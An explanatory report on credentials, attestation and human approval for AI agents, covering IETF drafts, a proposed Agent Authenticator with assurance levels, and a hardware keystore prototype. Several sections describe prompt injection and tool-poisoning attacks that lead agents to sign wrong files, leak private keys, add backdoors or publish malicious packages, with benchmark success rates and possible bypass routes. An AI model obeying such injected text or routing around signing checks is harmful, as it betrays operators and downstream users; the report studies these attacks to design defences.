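In such documents, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and MAY marks an option. The words have these defined meanings only when capitalized. AIMS is meant to be informational, so even a MUST in it binds only those who choose to follow the draft.

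| Subject | Wording in version 03 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Agents "MUST possess credentials that provide a cryptographic binding to the agent identifier" |
| Lifetime | Credentials "SHOULD be short-lived" and "MUST include an explicit expiration time" |
| Hardware protection of keys | Deployments "can improve the assurance of agent identity" with it, but it is "not required for interoperability" |
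| Attestation before issuance | Checks "may include hardware-backed evidence"; the draft "does not require any particular posture assessment mechanism" |
| Access by the language model | The model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials" |
| Human in the loop | The authorization server "MAY conclude" that a request "requires explicit user confirmation" |
| What follows if it does | The server "SHOULD either decline the request or obtain additional authorization" |

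In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues use "posture assessment" to mean checking an agent, its software and the machine it runs on. This check happens when a system issues or renews a credential, and the result can affect the credential's type and lifetime. The evidence can be a report from a confidential virtual machine or a statement by the operator, and a single signal may be enough. An agent with a software key could therefore satisfy AIMS with only a statement from its operator.

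Attestation was more prominent in the draft's first version. The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* slides on that version list attestation as a separate component, whereas version 03 treats it as part of provisioning. Proposals listed in June on the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page may still fill in the details. They cover attesting workloads and carrying the evidence inside the workloads' identity tokens, but the group had not adopted them. An individual IETF draft (2025) had also proposed numbered assurance levels for machines, but AIMS has none.

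AIMS also discourages some bearer credentials but allows others. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" and describe request signatures that cover a digest of the content as well as the address. Unlike a DPoP proof, such a signature would stop a thief who captured the request from attaching different files. But their list of credential formats includes SPIFFE's JWT-SVID, which they describe as a short-lived bearer credential. So a registry can't assume that a copied credential will fail just because the agent follows AIMS.

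The human-in-the-loop rules are stricter about how to record approval than about when to ask for it. An agent that asks its user for confirmation "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, for instance through the backchannel protocol CIBA, which sends a request to the user's phone. This would prevent a misled agent from simply reporting that its user had agreed. Kasselman and colleagues add that CIBA does not suit mid-task confirmations very well and that more design work may be needed.

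### Which program is asking?

Agents are hardest to identify on laptops, even though laptops often have good hardware for storing keys. A phone's keystore ties each key to one installed app, and a cloud platform starts the agent itself and can report what it started. On a laptop, the coding agent and a malicious install script usually run under the same user account. The TPM protects the key from both, but it usually cannot distinguish the agent's signature requests from the script's.

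Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, proposes an answer for 1Password, the maker of a password manager. A trusted application that the user has already installed holds the key and checks every program that asks for a credential:

1. At installation, the trusted application creates a key in the Secure Enclave or TPM and enrols the public half with an authorization server.
2. When the agent asks for a credential, the application asks the operating system who signed the agent's program file.
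3. If the signature is the expected one, the application issues an identity token that names the agent's publisher and lasts ten minutes at most.
4. The user logs in with a passkey or similar method, and the agent exchanges the user's token and its own for an access token that names them both.
5. For each call to a tool, the agent obtains a further token that lasts about a minute and contains a hash of the stated intent.

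The agent never holds a long-lived key. The server trusts the application, which trusts the operating system, so the server accepts the agent without attesting it. As with Ganesan's background program, an attacker who controls the operating system can defeat the check.

Enrolment has two tiers, both of which keep the key in secure hardware. In the managed-device tier, a company's device-management software helps confirm which machine the application is on. The user-anchored tier, for private and unmanaged machines, relies on the user's logged-in session. Someone who stole that session might be able to enrol their own machine, so the server gives this tier narrower permissions and requires step-up approval more often. Culea acknowledges that neither tier provides hardware-rooted proof of which program is running.

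A code signature identifies only a program file. If the agent is a script that runs in a general interpreter, the signature belongs to the interpreter, which also runs other people's scripts. An attacker can also start the genuine agent, as the malicious Nx packages did, and it would pass a signature check.

The tokens can still be stolen. Culea's design sends the access token to the service as a bearer token, and he concedes that another program running under the same account can read it from memory. By his figures, a stolen access token can be used for about 15 minutes.

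To show how the design limits prompt injection, Culea imagines a user asking the agent to open a pull request, and text the agent reads along the way telling it to delete a branch and push to production. The service refuses because no token exists for those actions. But in his sequence the agent itself hashes the intent and requests the token, so a misled agent could presumably declare the new intent and request a token for it. The access token's narrow scope would then stop the agent, because it covers only pull requests on one repository.

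Culea describes the architecture as a direction for the industry that nobody has fully shipped. The part in use, since July 2026, is 1Password for Claude. The password manager checks the connecting application's code signature, and the user approves each request. That approval would also give the user a chance to notice an agent that malware had started. The identity tokens, the token exchange and the tokens for single calls have not shipped yet.

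### Keys that need a person present

An agent's key can be set to sign only while a verified user is present, like the release approver's key on an Android phone. Hardt lets a provider require this each time a phone's durable key renews a token. In Culea's design, the trusted application can similarly ask the user for a gesture before issuing an identity token to a particularly sensitive agent.

This forces malware to wait for the user or prompt her and risk discovery, but it also interrupts unattended work. An eight-hour overnight job needs about eight fingerprints with one-hour tokens and 96 with five-minute tokens. With AAuth's 24-hour maximum, one fingerprint in the evening would cover anything the agent does before morning.

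The durable key signs only a request to renew a token, so a fingerprint would confirm that the user is present and willing to let the agent continue. The request does not include the package or the version, so even a fingerprint every five minutes would not be step-up approval.

### Where key strength affects approval

AAuth leaves the connection between key strength and human approval to policies set by several parties. The agent provider considers attestation and the device's state when deciding whether to renew a token, and the person server considers consent. The registry decides what it requires for each kind of access, and in AAuth's simplest mode it can accept an agent on its identity alone, with no consent step. A person server could ask for approval more often when an agent's key is weak, but the provider would have to report the key's strength, and Hardt requires neither.

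The person server also doesn't have to ask a person about every request. AAuth lets an agent propose a mission, a plain-language description of what it intends to do, which can then cover many requests. The server passes the mission, its history and the agent's justification to a decision-maker, which Hardt says may be a human or an AI. A misled agent may argue persuasively for an attacker's request, so a registry that wants a human to decide on a release can't assume that one did just because the person server consented.

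AIMS, too, leaves the connection to policy. The authorization server may ask for confirmation because of the level of access requested, and AIMS does not prevent it from also considering the key. Kasselman and colleagues put the content of such policies out of scope because they depend on each organisation's risks and legal duties. They require audit logs to record any posture assessment that influenced a decision, so an organisation whose policy considers the key can later check whether its systems followed that policy.

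Of the three designs, only 1Password's links them directly, through the enrolment tier. An agent on an unmanaged laptop has to ask its user for approval more often than the same agent on a managed one, even if both machines keep the key in the same model of TPM. Culea does not specify how often, and he does not exempt the managed tier from approval for sensitive actions.

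## The Agent Authenticator proposal and its four levels

AAuth and AIMS leave each service to decide how the strength of an agent's key should affect approval. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, a paper from November 2026, proposes numbered levels for such keys and a sample rule that combines a level with a person's approval. Ganesan has not built a full Agent Authenticator, so he has no measurements of performance, usability or deployment, and he calls his security analysis informal. He plans to start with Linux machines that have a TPM, macOS with the Secure Enclave, and one confidential-computing environment.

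The Agent Authenticator is a program that runs outside the agent, holds its keys and signs for it. It keeps a separate key for each service, and trusted software, rather than the language model, determines which service a signature is for. If a misled agent tries to upload a package to a fake registry, it can't get a signature that works at the real one. Browsers protect passkey users in the same way.

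### The four levels

| Level | Where the agent's key is | What malware on the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software, such as a file | Copy the key and use it anywhere |
| AL1 | In a platform keystore without hardware isolation; or the agent has only an identity from its cloud platform | Possibly copy the key or the platform's token, depending on its privileges |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware | Request signatures while it is there, but not copy the key |
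| AL3 | In a measured trusted environment that also isolates the agent's code | Little, unless it breaks into the environment or misleads the agent |

AL1 covers both keys held in an operating system's keystore and cloud workload identities. A keystore can keep a key from ordinary programs, but anyone who takes over the operating system can probably reach it. With a workload identity, the cloud platform identifies the calling program, but the service receives no hardware evidence. In both cases, the service relies on software it cannot check.

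AL2 protects the agent's key, and AL3 adds protection for the agent's code. This does not necessarily make the key safer from the agent itself. Programs inside an ordinary confidential virtual machine may be able to read the keys there, so the authenticator would still have to run separately from the agent within that environment.

These levels resemble NIST's AALs in name only. A coding agent that signs with a TPM key reaches only AAL1 because no person unlocks the key, but it reaches AL2 on Ganesan's scale, which does not count human factors. He caps legacy tokens at AL1, even on a machine with good hardware. This is sensible because a service that receives a bearer token gets no information about the key behind it.

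### Why services receive a level

In Ganesan's design, the registry receives a normalized level that means the same thing whichever company made the hardware, so it doesn't have to interpret each maker's evidence.

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the standard that names the parties to attestation, gives another reason for such an arrangement. Because the verifier signs the results, the service needs to trust only the verifier, not a long list of manufacturers. This makes the verifier a single point of failure, so the IETF suggests that a service wanting more security could ask the verifier to attest its own software first.

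A level discards information, however. The IETF draft *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing evidence into eight separate claims, including whether the hardware is genuine, which programs the machine has loaded and whether its memory is hidden from the host. The verifier gives each claim a number that falls into one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (explicitly untrustworthy) or none.

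The table applies four of these claims to two agents. The ratings are plausible assumptions, not results from a real verifier.

| Claim | Laptop with a TPM | Confidential virtual machine on an AMD Milan chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Affirming: genuine | Warning: genuine, with known vulnerabilities |
| Memory hidden from the host | None: a TPM can't provide this | Affirming: encrypted |
| Programs loaded | Affirming: only approved programs at start-up | Affirming: only approved programs at start-up |
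| Stored secrets | Affirming: encrypted with keys that never leave the TPM | Warning: encrypted without hardware-backed keys |
| Level on Ganesan's scale | AL2 | AL3, unless the verifier lowers it |

The level ranks the server above the laptop, but the separate claims show that each is stronger in some respects. Suppose the registry's staff read about the attack that extracted secrets from Milan chips and want to refuse those chips. If the registry receives only "AL3", it can't distinguish a Milan chip from a later one, so it must either refuse every AL3 agent or keep accepting Milan chips until the verifier downgrades them. With separate claims, it could refuse any agent whose hardware claim is a warning.

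Voit and colleagues also write that services need not treat different kinds of trusted environment as equivalent, and should require evidence of which kind is in use. A service that has this evidence, rather than only a single level, can detect an impossible claim, such as hidden memory on a machine whose only secure hardware is a TPM.

Their draft keeps the number of claims small because services would struggle to write policies for dozens of them. The simplest policy they describe accepts an attester if every claim is affirming, which is barely harder to apply than a minimum level. The strongest argument for sending only levels is privacy, since Ganesan notes that this makes it harder for services to link a device's activity. But a chip's model is far less identifying than its serial number, so a registry could receive the hardware type along with the level with only a modest loss of privacy.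 That seems the better compromise for a decision as consequential as publishing.

### Registration and the mandate

Before the agent can publish, its owner has to register it. For the package registry, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The authenticator generates a key pair for this registry alone, in the best storage the machine offers.
2. A verifier checks the evidence about the key and its environment and reduces it to a level.
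3. The registry records the public key and the level, but does not yet accept the credential.
4. The approver reads the proposed mandate and signs it with her passkey.
5. The registry verifies her signature and stores the mandate, and the credential becomes usable.

An attacker who enrols his own genuine device therefore cannot get past the third step unless he obtains a signature from the approver's passkey.

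The mandate describes permissions in the format of Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth. Ordinary OAuth uses short labels such as "write", which may cover everything in an account. The extension lets the mandate name particular actions on particular resources. A simplified mandate, with invented field names and values, might contain:

```
agent key:       7f3a...
service:         registry.example
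may do:          read, test and publish "date-tools"
needs approval:  publish "date-tools"
expires:         31 December 2026
```

The mandate lists the actions that need step-up approval, so the approver decides in advance how often the agent will interrupt her. If she lists too many actions, she may stop reading the prompts. If she omits an action, the agent can perform it without asking her whenever the service's own policy allows.

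An agent may also hand part of its work to another agent, which then needs a child mandate. Ganesan requires each child mandate to be a subset of its parent. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions the person signed and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are those passed down the chain, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

No agent in the chain can gain a permission the person did not grant at the start. The coding agent could let a helper run the tests for `date-tools` without letting it publish, but it couldn't give the helper access to a second package. A misled agent can still pass on all of its permissions, because the full set counts as a subset.

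Ganesan has not yet proved that his protocol maintains this property. He plans to model it in a tool such as Tamarin, which searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. He also wants to prove that a signature for one service never works at another and that nobody can reuse an approval.

### AgentData and the registry's checks

For each request, the authenticator signs a record called AgentData, which identifies the specific action and includes two flags. The `mb` flag means that the action is within the mandate, and the `ha` flag means that a human approved it.

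The closest existing structure is the authenticator data that a passkey signs at login. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current WebAuthn standard, describes a record of at least 37 bytes: a 32-byte hash of the site's identifier, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter. The passkey's device signs this record together with a hash of data from the browser, without interpreting that data.

An Agent Authenticator can't be so simple, because to set the `mb` flag it has to interpret the requested action and compare it with the mandate, and it can make mistakes in either step. For example, if the authenticator and the registry interpret an unusual package name differently, the authenticator could approve an upload that the registry applies to another package. The registry should therefore also compare the request with its own copy of the mandate.

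When the agent asks to publish, the registry can check the request in this order:

1. It looks up the credential and confirms that it has a registered mandate that has not expired.
2. It verifies the signature on the AgentData with the public key it recorded. Until this succeeds, anyone could have written the flags.
3. It confirms that the AgentData is fresh, names this registry and matches the uploaded files.
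4. It compares the credential's level with the minimum for publishing.
5. It checks the `mb` flag and compares the action with the stored mandate.
6. It checks the `ha` flag and verifies the approver's passkey signature on this AgentData.

If any check fails, the registry rejects the upload. Checking the level before asking for approval avoids prompting the approver about a request that the registry would reject anyway.

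The passkey signature in the last step matters more than the `ha` flag, because the flag is only as reliable as the program that set it. WebAuthn similarly uses a flag to show that the device checked a fingerprint or PIN, and a service has to examine the device's attestation to assess that flag, according to W3C. With an agent, the registry can get better evidence than a flag, because the approver's signature comes from a separate key that the agent's machine doesn't hold.

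WebAuthn's signature counter would be less useful for agents than for people. The counter goes up with every signature, so a number no higher than the last one may mean that the key was cloned. But W3C warns that the device may also be faulty, or the service may have processed two requests in the wrong order. People rarely log in twice in the same second, but an agent may send dozens of requests at once, so a registry that blocked every such mismatch would often stop legitimate agents.

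### The publishing rule at each level

Ganesan's sample rule, "publishing requires AL2 and human approval", sets two conditions. If *L* is the credential's level and *h* is 1 when a person has approved this release and 0 otherwise, the registry publishes only if

*L* ≥ 2 and *h* = 1.

| Agent's credential | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: key in a file | Refused | Refused |
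| AL1: keystore without hardware isolation, or cloud identity alone | Refused | Refused |
| AL2: key in a TPM | Refused | Published |
| AL3: agent in a measured trusted environment | Refused | Published |

Under this rule, an agent needs at least AL2 to be eligible to publish. Moving from AL2 to AL3 changes nothing under the rule, and a person is still needed.

An AL0 agent is refused even when a person has approved the exact files, because the minimum level limits who can request that approval. Suppose a thief copies an AL0 key and waits until the project announces a new version. He uploads his own files from his own computer, and the approver, who expects a release, may well approve them. At AL2, the thief would have to run code on the agent's machine to send the same request.

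npm's staged publishing, where a maintainer has to release every upload, shows what a registry gets from approval without a floor. The upload works with any type of token, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026). A stolen AL0 token is therefore enough to place a malicious version in the queue, though not to release it.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends a stricter arrangement, in which a project uses trusted publishing and npm accepts only staged uploads from its pipeline, so the pipeline can't release anything directly. Yet trusted publishing relies on an identity that the build platform gives the pipeline, which looks like AL1 on Ganesan's scale. Under his rule, a registry would refuse a release from this setup even after a maintainer had approved it. A registry that adopted the rule would have to persuade many projects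 to move their releases to machines with attested hardware.

Whether the minimum level is worth its drawbacks depends on how carefully people review releases. A maintainer who inspects the files will probably catch a thief's upload no matter which key the thief used, and npm's approach then protects more packages with less effort. The minimum level matters more when maintainers approve releases out of habit.

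The two systems also require different kinds of approval. In Ganesan's design, the passkey signs the AgentData for one action. npm's documentation page *Staged publishing* describes a batch option, still rolling out, that lets a maintainer release up to 100 versions, each from a different package, with a single second-factor challenge. This is convenient for a project that releases many packages together, but the maintainer could overlook one that a worm had altered in a long list. However, npm lets the maintainer download and inspect the staged files before approving, which is more informative than a fingerprint prompt on a phone.

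### A hypothetical rule that waives approval at AL3

Under a different rule, which Ganesan does not propose, the registry would publish if *L* = 3, or if *L* = 2 and *h* = 1. An agent in a measured trusted environment could then release packages overnight without human approval. Owners would also have a reason to pay for the stronger environment, a reason the actual rule doesn't give them.

Under the hypothetical rule, a prompt injection in a bug report could cause an AL3 agent to publish a malicious release of a package its mandate covers, and every remaining check would succeed. Under the actual rule, the approver would get an unexpected prompt and could refuse. Without that prompt, the first person to notice might be a user who has already installed the package.

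The waiver's added risk depends on how often the approver refuses harmful requests. If misled agents request *r* harmful releases a year and the approver refuses a fraction *c* of them, *r*(1 − *c*) get through when approval is required and *r* get through when it is waived. The waiver therefore adds *rc* harmful releases a year. If the approver accepts everything by habit, *c* is close to zero and the waiver adds little risk. If she refuses half of ten harmful requests, the waiver doubles the number of harmful releases from five to ten.

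The waiver would leave releases from AL3 agents unreviewed, although AL3 offers no extra protection against misleading text. Fewer prompts could plausibly make people more careful with the remaining ones, but those would be for releases from AL2 agents. It would be better to waive approval for actions that do little harm when they go wrong, such as publishing a test version that nobody installs by default. The registry could allow that at AL2 as well.

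A waiver would also give an owner with an AL2 machine a reason to forge evidence for AL3, because she would no longer have to approve every release. Under the actual rule, that forgery gains her nothing at the registry.

### Security claims and limits

Ganesan thinks his design would have blocked three of five documented incidents and contained the other two, though he describes these judgements as qualitative. His "blocked" ratings for the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks are too generous.

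He rates Nx as blocked because the malware would find no credentials on disk. That holds for credentials the authenticator manages, but developers also keep login keys and API keys on the same machines, and the Nx script collected those too. For Shai-Hulud, he relies on approval for every release and on credentials that don't work from other machines. Tying credentials to a machine hardly hinders a worm that publishes from the victim's own machine, and approval would stop it only if maintainers refused the prompts.

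The "contained" rating for the GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs depends on how the owner writes the mandate. The agent could not publish outside the repositories the mandate names. But if the owner named both the private repositories and the public one because the agent needed them all, the agent could still copy private data into the public one.

Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights on the agent's machine can defeat the authenticator's check on which process asked for a signature. Such an attacker could probably also make the authenticator set the `mb` flag on a forbidden action, which is another reason for the registry to compare the action with its own copy of the mandate.

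At AL2, an attacker who has compromised a laptop can send a publishing request from it, but he can't produce the approver's passkey signature if the passkey is on her phone, so the release still depends on her approval. This is the main advantage of asking on a second device. For actions that need no approval, only the mandate limits him until someone cleans the laptop or revokes the credential. Ganesan suggests studying stronger isolation for laptops, such as running each agent in a small virtual machine with its own attestation.

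The authenticator also keeps a signed log in which each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so deleting an entry from the middle leaves a visible break. The log ties each action to a credential and to the person who authorized it. After an attack by an administrator, though, the log may contain properly signed entries for requests the agent never made.

Approval fatigue weakens the protection that remains against such an attacker. Ganesan tries to reduce this fatigue by asking only about the actions listed in the mandate and by showing approvers exactly what they are signing. The value of *c* for this design's approvers and much of the benefit of the publishing rule will remain unknown until someone does the user studies he calls for.

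Finally, AL2 and AL3 depend on the attestation roots of hardware and cloud companies. If someone used a leaked attestation key to pass off a software key as AL2 or AL3, the registry, which receives only the level, would have no evidence of its own to contradict the verifier. The forger would still need a mandate. If he tricked the approver into signing one that lasts three months, Ganesan's rule would still require him to get her approval for every release. The hypothetical waiver would remove that requirement, so he could publish any number of malicious versions until the mandate expired or somebody revoked the credential.

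## A hardware key store that an agent can call

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, August 2026) tests a prototype with a design similar to Ganesan's Agent Authenticator. An agent requests signatures on commits and documents through an MCP server. The private key is in a hardware key store, such as a TPM, and the server reaches it through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface for such devices.

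Malware can't copy the agent's device-bound key, but the hardware signs any request that arrives through a valid session, including one caused by prompt injection. The prototype uses the python-pkcs11 library, whose documentation, *Applied PKCS #11*, states that any logged-in session can use a private key. An optional setting requires authentication for every use, but if the agent runs unattended, software would supply the PIN for both genuine and injected requests.

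### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this kind of problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

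The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

The signing agent similarly has the operator's authority to use the key, but text written by strangers can influence which file it asks the key store to sign. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with a payment triggered by text in an email. The service that finally makes the payment can authenticate the caller but cannot determine that the email caused the request.

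A language model may not be repairable in the way Tymshare's compiler was. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from data. He recommends safeguards outside the model that follow fixed rules and limit what the system can do.

### Two ways to sign a commit

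Sambrook and Sovio explain their safeguards with two examples. In the first, the operator has already reviewed an exact patch and only wants the agent to apply and commit it:

1. Before the agent starts, the operator computes a hash of the commit the patch will produce and registers it with the server.
2. The agent reads the repository, applies the patch and asks for a signature.
3. The server hashes the content the agent wants signed and compares the result with the registered hash.

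An injected instruction may cause the agent to change the patch, but the server then refuses because the hashes differ. The agent cannot register the attacker's version first because it has no access to the tool that registers hashes.

In the second example, the operator asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the result. The agent can write the patch only after reading the repository, so the operator has no hash to register beforehand. The server holds the request until a person approves it, and refuses it if nobody answers in time. If text in a README file has led the agent to include a backdoor, the approver has to find it in the patch.

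The operator could turn the second case into the first by letting the agent write the patch without access to the key, then reviewing the patch and registering its hash for a new session. The agent could then commit the patch without interrupting anyone.

A language model also screens each request and can refuse it or refer it to a person, but this filter proved unreliable in the tests and the guarantee does not rest on it. Unless the filter refuses outright, the result depends on the hash and on two warning signs:

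| Registered hash | Agent fetched outside content, or filter unsure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | No | The key store signs without asking anyone |
| Matches | Yes | A person must approve |
| Differs | Yes or no | The server refuses |
| None | Yes or no | A person must approve |

The approval in the second row adds little protection, because the content is exactly what the operator registered. In the prototype, fetching a web page triggers this approval but reading a local file does not. Sambrook and Sovio warn that an agent that can save a fetched page could avoid the approval by reading the page back as a local file. If the server also requires approval whenever there is no hash, the agent would gain only a signature on content the operator had already registered.

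*ZeroGate* (2026) uses the same principle for uploads to cloud storage. The request fixes the destination and a SHA-256 hash of the content before the agent receives authority to upload. Changed content needs a new approval, because checking only the destination would let the agent upload a different document there.

### What the hash covers

For a commit, the prototype hashes the message together with Git's identifier for the complete set of files, so changing any file changes the hash. It leaves out the time and the previous commit's identifier, which the operator can't know in advance. As a result, Git cannot yet verify these signatures, although Sambrook and Sovio think further engineering can solve this.

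A hash of one file protects less, because the file may call on others. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 20 public repositories where a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, calls on other files. Of 542 commits that changed a file the run reads, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so a check on its hash would still have passed. Hossen chose repositories with such links, so the percentage does not apply to repositories in general.

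The server's checks also depend on the agent having no other way to use the key. Git can use the same hardware directly through OpenSSH, which bypasses every check in the server. If the agent can run commands on a machine set up this way, an ordinary `git commit` would produce a signature without a hash comparison or an approval. Sambrook and Sovio therefore tell operators to keep separate keys for people and agents.

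Like Ganesan's authenticator, the server relies on an uncompromised operating system. But when Sambrook and Sovio attacked its sessions directly, all 80 of their attempts to reuse a login, forge a session token, change the recorded user request or exceed the limit on signatures failed.

### The prompt injection test

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security cases for agents that use tools. Sambrook and Sovio combined its injection template, which imitates a message from the user, with their own attack goals. The agents' legitimate task was to sign a contract, in some cases after finding the request in a set of emails. The injected instructions were to sign another file or to read out the private key.

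Sambrook and Sovio combined three user tasks with four attack goals to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), both with and without the defence, for 144 trials in each condition. In the trials with the defence, the test program registered the contract's hash before the agent started.

| Attack goal | Trials in each condition | Successes at baseline | Successes with the full defence |
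|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file (two goals) | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 |
| Sign another file before the main task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 |
| All | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 |

The total combines two threats that *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists separately, theft of a credential and misuse by the agent that rightfully has it. The baselines also differ. For the signing attacks, Sambrook and Sovio kept the same key store in the baseline and switched off only the server's checks. For key theft, they gave the baseline agent a readable key file instead of a key store.

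The signing attacks are therefore the better test of the confused deputy problem. They succeeded in 18 of 108 baseline trials (16.7%), even though the agent never had access to the key. When a hash was registered, the server rejected every attempt to sign the wrong file.

The baseline rate is a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed in practice. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow all instructions, so that refusals would not hide the effect of the defence. They also excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because the injection attack succeeded in only 1 of its 48 trials. Including it would lower the combined baseline to 27 of 192, or about 14%.

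Sambrook and Sovio give an upper confidence limit of 2.6% on the share of attacks that get through the defence. That limit assumes the 144 trials are independent, but they repeat 12 scenarios at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. The better reason to trust the result for the signing attacks is that a different file has a different hash, whatever the model does.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

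An attacker can also reach the agent by hiding instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025) is a benchmark for this attack, which is called tool poisoning. The agent reads the description when deciding which tool to use, so the attack can work before the agent has opened any document.

With no defence, MCPTox's original attacks succeeded against the three models in 37% to 48% of trials, with 60 trials per model. These attacks target general tools, such as file and email tools. When Sambrook and Sovio rewrote them for signing tools, the baseline success rate fell to between 3% and 9%.

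The next test used three stronger attacks written for the key store. Without the defence, these succeeded in 9 of 9 trials with gpt-oss-120b, 8 of 9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and none of 9 with Qwen2.5-72B. With the defence, a registered hash, none succeeded with any model. The server compares only the content, so the defence works the same way whether the attacker's instruction came from a document or a tool description.

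Sambrook and Sovio also tested the first two models on open-ended requests to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. The operator could not register a hash for these requests. At baseline, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 trials with gpt-oss-120b and in all 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None succeeded when the server required approval.

That result is much weaker than the one for registered hashes. Nobody was there to answer the approval requests, so they all expired and the server treated them as refused. The test shows that the server waits for a person, but not whether that person would refuse the attacker's file.

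*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure does not show how often people approve harmful ones. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge the risk of approval fatigue, and their prototype does not limit how many requests an operator receives.

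### Legitimate requests

Sambrook and Sovio also tested four legitimate signing tasks on each of the three models, with and without the defence, because a defence that refused every request would stop every attack. With or without the defence, one model did not attempt the two tasks that began with emails, which left 20 of the 24 runs. The agents completed all 20, ten with the defence and ten without.

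Of the ten completed runs with the defence, eight needed no approval. The other two were open-ended inbox tasks and went to the approval step, where the test program approved them automatically. This proportion depends on the choice of tasks and does not estimate how often a real operator would be interrupted. The sample is also small. By the method Sambrook and Sovio use, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 72%.

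The runs also only partly test the coding examples, because the agents mainly signed documents and the prototype gives them no tool for writing files. A coding agent that writes its own patches could well need approval for most of its commits.

### The emulator and the TPM

Sambrook and Sovio ran all the attack tests on SoftHSMv2, a software emulator of a key store. OpenDNSSEC's *SoftHSM* describes the emulator as a way to explore PKCS#11 without a hardware module. They ran their general software tests and measured speed on a real Infineon TPM, but did not repeat the injection tests there.

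Using an emulator instead of a TPM chip probably makes no difference to the signing attacks, because the server compares the hashes before the request reaches the key store. The key-theft result is harder to apply to a chip. The agent found no key file through the tools it had, but a test on an emulator can't establish whether a chip would resist key extraction, which depends on the chip's design.

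The TPM did make signing slower:

| Measurement | Emulator | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Signing operation alone | about 1 ms | about 341 ms |
| Whole request without the filter | about 10 ms | about 350 ms |
| Whole request with the filter | about 1,069 ms | about 1,409 ms |
| Average with 20 agents at once, without the filter | 168 ms | 31 seconds |

The hash comparison for a fixed rule takes less than a millisecond, and the filter adds about a second to each request. Neither delay matters much for a developer who signs a few commits a day.

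The TPM is less suitable when many agents share it. With 20 agents, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, mostly because sessions expired while the agents waited for the chip. No request failed with five agents, although the average wait was six seconds. Sambrook and Sovio suggest longer sessions or fewer agents per chip.

### Why key strength did not affect approval

Sambrook and Sovio moved from the emulator to the TPM by changing the path to one software library. This is roughly a move from AL0 to AL2 on Ganesan's scale, but the rules for human approval stayed the same. With either key store, a commit needed new approval unless its hash was registered.

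This follows from the server's design. The trials did not include a policy that requires fewer approvals for stronger keys, but the baseline trials show why such a policy would be risky. The signing attacks succeeded without the key leaving its store, so a key that is harder to copy would not have stopped them. A registered hash stopped the attacks because the agent could no longer choose what to sign.

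A simpler design would keep the key in hardware and ask a person to approve every signature. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their design has little advantage over this one when the operator can't register a hash beforehand. When the operator can, their design moves the decision from signing to registration. This is useful only if someone has reviewed the content, since a program can also compute and register a hash of something nobody has read.

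Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the same principle to payments by fixing the amount and the recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would work for a bill the operator expects, but an agent looking for the cheapest flight would need a further decision before paying, because the price and the airline are not known until it has searched.

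## Agent payments and the European rules on payer authentication

European Union law already requires the amount and recipient of many online payments to be fixed before the money moves, as Sambrook and Sovio suggest for agents. The payer approves both, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. These rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019. It binds payment service providers, such as banks and card issuers, and does not mention AI agents.

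The regulation supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). In 2023 the Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of that directive, so the limits described here may change.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent let a person sign limits in advance and leave the final purchase to an agent. For example, an agent could buy concert tickets for someone the moment they go on sale, but she would not have approved the exact amount, and perhaps not the exact seller.

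### Strong customer authentication

Strong customer authentication requires at least two of three factors, which the regulation calls knowledge, possession and inherence (a fingerprint, for example). NIST recognises the same three factors. Authentication produces a code that the bank may accept only once. It must be impossible to forge a code or to work out a new one from an old one.

When a payer authenticates with something they possess, the bank must take measures "designed to prevent replication" of it. A device-bound key meets this aim directly, but a key stored in an ordinary file would be hard to justify. The regulation doesn't require a particular grade of hardware, and its text leaves unclear whether a synced passkey is good enough.

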